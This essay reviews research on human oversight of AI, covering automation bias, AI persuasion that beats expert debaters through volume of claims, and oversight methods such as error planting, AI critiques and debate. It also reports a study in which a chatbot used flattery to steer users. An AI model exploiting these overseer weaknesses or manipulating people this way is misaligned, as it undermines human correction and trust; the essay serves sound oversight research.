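The first pair of figures is better evidence of unawareness than the second. The suggestions were one-sided, with 86 per cent of the complete sentences supporting the intended view. However, the question asked about balance and reasonableness together, and a person can find a one-sided suggestion reasonable. People who denied that the assistant had influenced them, on the other hand, may often have been right. The favourable assistant raised agreement by only ten percentage points, so most people would probably have given the same survey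 answer without it.

A 2026 study in *Science Advances*, by some of the same researchers, used more divisive subjects, such as the death penalty. The study tested more than 2,500 people in two experiments, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Biased suggestions moved people's opinions almost half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of them. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

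*Reactive Writers* (2026) may explain why people miss the influence. It found that people writing with AI stop searching their own memories for ideas and instead evaluate the ideas the AI presents. If so, a writer who wonders afterwards whether the assistant swayed her will remember weighing an argument and agreeing with it. That memory may be accurate, but it leaves out the arguments she would have thought of by herself, so it can falsely reassure her. The same can happen to people who search their thoughts for other biases.

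People may not remove a distortion even when they know about it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write political opinions with and without AI. Readers thought the AI-assisted writers were more opinionated and more competent, among other things. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but even when they knew about them, they still preferred the AI-assisted text.

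Warnings have had mixed results. The *Science Advances* study found that people remained susceptible even after a "can make mistakes" disclaimer. But in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified tissue samples with an AI that made systematic mistakes, and a warning reduced the bias they carried into later work without the AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT was less persuasive after people read that its training favoured the other party.

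However, the chatbot in that last experiment had instructions to stay truthful and to argue for views that most economists share. The warning may therefore have made people more resistant to accurate information. A supervisor needs to tell the system's good advice from its bad advice, and a warning that makes her more suspicious of all of it doesn't help her do that.

### Losing an argument to an AI

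A supervisor may also ask an AI system to defend its answer, and recent systems argue very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

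Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. In a later study, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but they still did not match it.

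The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims.

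People were bad at detecting when a persuader was inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". The feeling of having learnt a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones. A supervisor who feels better informed after a long explanation from an AI system shouldn't take that feeling as a sign that the explanation was correct.

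When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a supervisor who approves a loan or a line of code acts on what she believes that day. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity straight after the chat, and the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

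These people were paid volunteers chatting with a partner whose task was to persuade them. A supervisor may be harder to persuade because she knows that her job is to find mistakes and she can look things up, although the experiment didn't test this. But an AI can still produce claims much faster than she can check them.

### Are people and AI better together?

Human oversight might still improve decisions on average, despite these errors. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI generally did better than people working alone. But on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

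Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when the people outperformed the AI to begin with, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. The combinations also tended to do worse on tasks that involved making decisions and better on tasks that involved creating something.

A supervisor who catches many of a system's errors can still make the results worse. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 cases right. A supervisor corrects five of its ten mistakes but also overrules six of its correct answers, so 89 cases end up right. To improve on the system, she has to overrule it correctly more often than wrongly, and the better the system is, the fewer mistakes she can correct.

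Medical studies of language models have found something similar. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed such studies in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone, though they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

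If Vaccaro and colleagues' pattern holds, then as AI improves, more supervisors will lower average accuracy when they intervene. That wouldn't make supervision pointless, because average accuracy counts all mistakes equally. A supervisor who wrongly overrules six harmless answers but stops one fatal dose has done her job, even though she lowered average accuracy.

### A duty to remain aware

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which implies that awareness can help with it. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed this duty to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

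Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that its drafting history doesn't explain why. They also argue that it is awkward to make the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias when many of its causes, such as a supervisor's workload, are under the control of the organisation that uses the system. They question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly, rather than only require awareness of it.

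Meaningful compliance would also be hard to verify. An inspector can check that the software came with a warning and that the recruiter attended a course, but not whether she can tell which of her verdicts resulted from the ranking.

The policy scholar Ben Green makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that most of the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. As a result, he argues, the policies create a false sense of security about flawed algorithms and make the vendors and officials responsible for those algorithms less accountable. For example, if hiring software ranks applicants unfairly, its maker can point out that a recruiter approved every decision.

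Green proposes that institutions should have to justify using an algorithm at all, present evidence that any human oversight they rely on works, and submit both to democratic review.

Defenders of human review say that a person can catch errors and bias that the machine would miss, and that people affected by a decision need someone who is answerable for it. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment gives the first point some support, because review by very experienced radiologists was far from reliable but much better than none. They were right in almost half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong, and a system acting alone would have got all of those cases wrong.

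The second point is weaker if the supervisor could not have known that the system had swayed her. Somebody should answer for an unfair ranking, but it seems wrong to blame the recruiter for missing an influence that hardly anyone could detect. Green's proposal handles this better because it would require the institution to find out beforehand whether its supervisors can catch the errors they are supposed to. It doesn't require getting rid of supervisors, so many defenders of human review could accept it.

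### Checking an answer or judging how it looks

Self-knowledge matters much less when a supervisor can check the answer directly. A programmer can run an AI system's code on test cases, and a lawyer can look up a court ruling that the system cites. If the code fails or the ruling doesn't exist, the supervisor can catch the mistake even if the system was persuasive and she is completely wrong about what influenced her.

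The recruiter can check whether an applicant has the degree he claims, but she can't look up whether he would be the best person for the job. She has to rely on how good he seems to her, and the ranking may have changed that.

Many tasks fall between these extremes, because a check exists but takes time. The supervisor has to choose which answers to check, and she will probably choose the ones that look doubtful. She may therefore miss wrong answers that sound confident, much as raters overlooked more factual errors in assertive answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A safeguard should work the other way, because the supervisor's judgement is the only protection against mistakes in output that is hard to verify.

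Having AI systems explain themselves may not solve this. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), which summarises a review of 45 studies, reports that explanations can increase doctors' trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones. An explanation is most useful when it gives the supervisor something to check. A radiologist who is told that a scan is abnormal because of a shadow in one corner can look at that corner, but a recruiter who is told that an applicant has "strong leadership potential" has only been given another opinion.

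People who supervise AI systems sometimes find out later whether a judgement was right, but only for some cases. When a radiologist sends a patient for a biopsy, she learns whether the scan showed cancer. If the AI wrongly clears a scan and she agrees, there is no biopsy, and she may not learn of the mistake for years. A recruiter is in a worse position, because she sees how the people she hires turn out but rarely hears what became of those she rejected. If using AI software has led her to undervalue older applicants, she may never see the evidence that would correct her.

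## What makes human judgement more reliable where introspection fails?

If an employer worries that software is swaying his recruiter, asking her to explain every decision in writing is a weak safeguard, because she could sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with her decision. Having to give reasons can also change the decision, sometimes for the worse.

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others had to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

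Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing the reasons for a preference can focus people on the wrong criteria. A rater might prefer an answer because it is clear, but cite its numbered list because a list is easy to point to, and then start favouring lists. Evaluating every attribute also seems to worsen judgement, by making the options look more alike.

The jam study was small, direct replications are hard to find, and someone who disagrees with an expert about jam hasn't necessarily made a mistake. In a follow-up by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), students chose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with it three weeks later. Giving reasons can also help, as it did for people who had to justify each move in the disc-and-peg puzzle. It probably does the most harm when what matters is hard to put into words.

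*A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025), a paper on psychiatric experts in legal cases, argues that self-awareness alone is not enough to counter bias and that experts need structured external procedures. Several such procedures exist, and none requires people to know what swayed them.

### What averaging can and cannot do

The simplest procedure is to ask several people. Suppose that some recruiters score the same applicant out of 100. The software has led all of them to score him 10 points too high, and each also makes errors of her own, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If those individual errors are independent, the error in the recruiters' average score follows a simple formula:

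mean squared error = shared bias² + variance ÷ number of judges

The variance here is 400, the square of the standard deviation. Individual errors partly cancel out, so they matter less as the number of judges grows, but the bias remains because every judge shares it. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Judges | Calculation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(100 + 400) | 22.4 |
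| 4 | √(100 + 100) | 14.1 |
| 100 | √(100 + 4) | 10.2 |

Adding more recruiters could never bring the error below 10. The limit is higher if their individual errors also tend to go in the same direction, perhaps because a vague answer misleads them all in the same way. If the correlation between any two recruiters' individual errors is 0.25, a quarter of the variance in those errors never averages out, and the total error stays above 14.1.

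Hiding the ranking from half of the recruiters would help more. With four recruiters, it would reduce the bias in their average from 10 to 5 and its typical error from 14.1 to 11.2.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested majority voting among people checking AI-written sentences for accuracy. Individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time. The majority verdict, from an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6 per cent of the time. If the raters' mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every sentence, a majority of five would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. Evidently, some sentences misled most of the people who checked them. Voting therefore removed only about a fifth of the errors, while requiring more than five times as many ratings.

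Discussing a question in a group may not make people's answers more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read a debate between two AI models and then answered a question about an unfamiliar technology. Small groups then discussed the question for three to ten minutes, and their members' accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent.

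Carro and colleagues report better results from voting, but most of the improvement came from reading the debate. In the pooled data, individuals were right 61.3 per cent of the time after the debate, a majority vote 62.5 per cent, and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3 per cent. Panels of AI judges didn't become significantly more accurate when they grew from three members to seven.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

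Structured judgement means choosing the criteria before seeing any cases, scoring each criterion separately, and combining the scores by a fixed rule. It prevents a recruiter who likes an experienced candidate from then deciding that experience matters most.

The evidence that structure makes human judgement more reliable comes mainly from settings other than AI oversight. Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that scores from structured job interviews correlate at 0.42 with later performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. In psychiatry, *Threats to Objectivity in Risk Assessment for Individuals with Borderline Personality Disorder* (2026) reports that structured guidelines have significantly improved predictions of violence, although biases still affect how experts interpret what they find.

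People asked to score several qualities separately may still let one affect their score for another. Hosking and colleagues had raters score AI-written answers on several qualities, and the raters still marked irrelevant answers down for factual accuracy. A company could give each rater only one quality to judge, though it would then need more raters.

In Wilson and Schooler's second study, students who evaluated every attribute of the courses chose worse, but nobody had told them which attributes mattered, so the result is weaker evidence against structured judgement than it seems. A good interview scheme uses criteria that have predicted performance in the past. A checklist that a recruiter makes up herself may just organise her biases. Raters face a similar difficulty, because there is seldom a record of which answers helped the people who read them.

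### Considering the opposite

Considering the opposite means asking someone why a suggestion might be wrong. A suggested figure tends to bring supporting thoughts to mind, and the question makes her look for reasons against it. She doesn't need to know how she reached her judgement, so the technique doesn't depend on introspection. Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues reported in 2000 that a suggested price had less influence on car experts' valuations if the experts first had to say what might be wrong with it.

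The evidence from people using AI is mixed. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes building the method into diagnostic software for ophthalmologists, but it studied how they perceived the software, not whether their diagnoses improved. The method is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before they accept a machine's advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that such methods have reduced over-reliance on AI, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating. *Who Does What*, a review of the roles people give AI in decisions, notes that cognitive forcing has sometimes made automation bias worse.

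*AI Watchdog* (2026) found no significant benefit from warning people about manipulation and making them write a response. In its experiment, 150 people made choices, such as booking a hotel, with a chatbot that used flattery and other tricks to steer them. Without any protection, they followed its steering 71.7 per cent of the time. A brief warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7 per cent. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0 per cent, which was not significantly different from having no protection. It was not significantly different from the warning alone either, so the writing may have done no harm. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues, in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce the effect of biased AI advice on decisions about mental-health emergencies.

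The brief warning worked even though people who received it were no better at identifying the manipulation. Across the experiment, 80 per cent of people never flagged a manipulative message. So people can resist an influence without recognising it. However, the warnings came from another AI system, which *AI Watchdog* acknowledges is itself "a second layer of persuasion".

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

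A supervisor can also record her own verdict before seeing the machine's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 150 members of the public. Each person read witness testimony in three criminal cases and saw a fictitious AI system's assessment of the defendant's guilt, which was wrong in the last case. Half the participants gave their verdict before seeing the assessment, and the others gave theirs afterwards.

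In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2 per cent of those who judged first gave the correct verdict, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who had already seen the AI's assessment. But having their own verdict on record did little to help the people who judged first stand by it. Once they had seen the assessment and could confirm or change their verdict, only 43.2 per cent were correct, which was not significantly better than the 34.2 per cent among those who had started with the AI's assessment.

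Judging first was also a disadvantage in the two cases where the AI was right. In those cases, 63.2 per cent of people who saw the AI's assessment first got both right, compared with 35.1 per cent of those judging unaided. If each person's two answers were independent, accuracy was about 80 and 59 per cent per case. On that assumption, people who saw the AI's assessment first gave a slightly higher share of correct verdicts across all three cases (65 per cent against 62), even though the AI was wrong in one.

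So the employer should keep both the recruiter's first verdict and her final one. He could send cases where they differ to someone who hasn't seen the ranking. This takes extra time, but it lets him measure the software's influence without asking her about it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two such measures. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their own answer for the machine's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the machine's answer, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If the recruiter gives an applicant 60, the software gives him 80 and she settles on 70, she has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5.

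These measures can miss some of a biased system's influence, because working with it can distort the judgements people make before they see its next answer, as Glickman and Sharot's experiments with moving dots showed. A weight of 0.5 also doesn't show whether the recruiter was right to change their judgement.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can test whether supervisors catch mistakes by planting some. *EduPanel* (2026) reports such a test of experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings.

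If a system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, supervisors like these would catch 22 of the mistakes but also raise 95 false alarms, so fewer than one in five of their objections would be justified.

The experts revised their ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21 per cent) as when it was right (17 per cent). *EduPanel* suggests that they often recognised a problem without changing their ratings. This can be reasonable, since an expert who was right to begin with has no reason to change her rating when she spots the AI's mistake.

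Of the methods here, planting errors gives an employer the most direct evidence about a particular recruiter, but it takes many cases. If she catches 22 of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate could easily be 14 points higher or lower than the measured 44%. The errors also have to resemble real ones, and somebody must remove them before they affect an applicant. Even then, the test measures her general reliability but doesn't identify which of her other verdicts the ranking swayed.

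### Evidence and critiques from AI

AI systems can help people check AI output, but that help can also mislead them. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker and tested several ways of showing its work to raters. They focused on the sentences the fact-checker was least confident about, where raters working alone were right 69.3 per cent of the time.

Showing raters only the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found raised their accuracy to 73.3 per cent. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not reduce their accuracy. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 per cent when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. There was no significant benefit overall.

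Jain and colleagues then used the fact-checker's verdict on sentences where its confidence was high. For the other 280 of 1,918 sentences, they used the majority verdict of raters who were shown evidence. This combination was right 91.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.7 per cent for the fact-checker alone. But in a later round, when the raters had had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and showing them everything, including the fact-checker's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help. An organisation would therefore have to keep retesting any help it gives its raters.

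Pointing people to evidence has also worked in legal review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked debt cases against a list of legal requirements, and an AI assistant that supplied citations raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. Everyone used the list, so the result supports providing citations but doesn't show whether the list helped.

A written critique helps a supervisor more than a citation does, because it explains what is wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that AI critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that AI critics also invent problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of research papers. The top-rated human reviewer's points were correct 92.3 per cent of the time. The AI reviewers raised more significant issues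 than that reviewer, but their points were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often.

Even an accurate critique can introduce a new influence on human judgement. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports from a feasibility study that a detailed AI critique can cover a wide range of evidence while also influencing which issues human supervisors focus on. A supervisor could carefully check every problem the critique lists and miss one it leaves out.

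### Debate between AI models

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person judges which answer is right. Supporters hope that false claims will be easier to expose than to defend, so that the judge can reach the right answer without knowing the subject.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. After a debate, their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. After a conversation with a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time, it went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The adviser had a strong influence in both directions:

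| Person's first answer | Adviser argued for | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right answer | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong answer | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right answer | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong answer | 18.9% |

The advantage of debate therefore depends on how often a single adviser would be wrong. With the rows combined, people were right 84 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for the right answer and 37 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, one that was right about 70 per cent of the time would do as well as a debate, and an even more reliable one would do better. But a supervisor's job is to catch the system's errors, and a single adviser does the most harm when it is wrong.

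Carro and colleagues' results are weaker than they first appear. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, while with a single adviser it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. But the people who read a debate had started below chance, so just guessing again would have raised their accuracy to about 50 per cent. With about 100 people in each group, the nine-point difference between the final scores could also easily be due to chance. People's confidence after a debate was informative, though. Those who rated it at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, so an organisation could recheck the less confident verdicts first.

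Jain and colleagues found no benefit from a shorter version of debate, in which raters saw one argument for each side and the two AI models never replied to each other. It didn't help when the fact-checker was right or hurt when it was wrong, and they suggest that raters may have ignored it. Debate may also become less effective as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study that compared four kinds of oversight game with the same gap in strength between the supervisor and the system. Debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.
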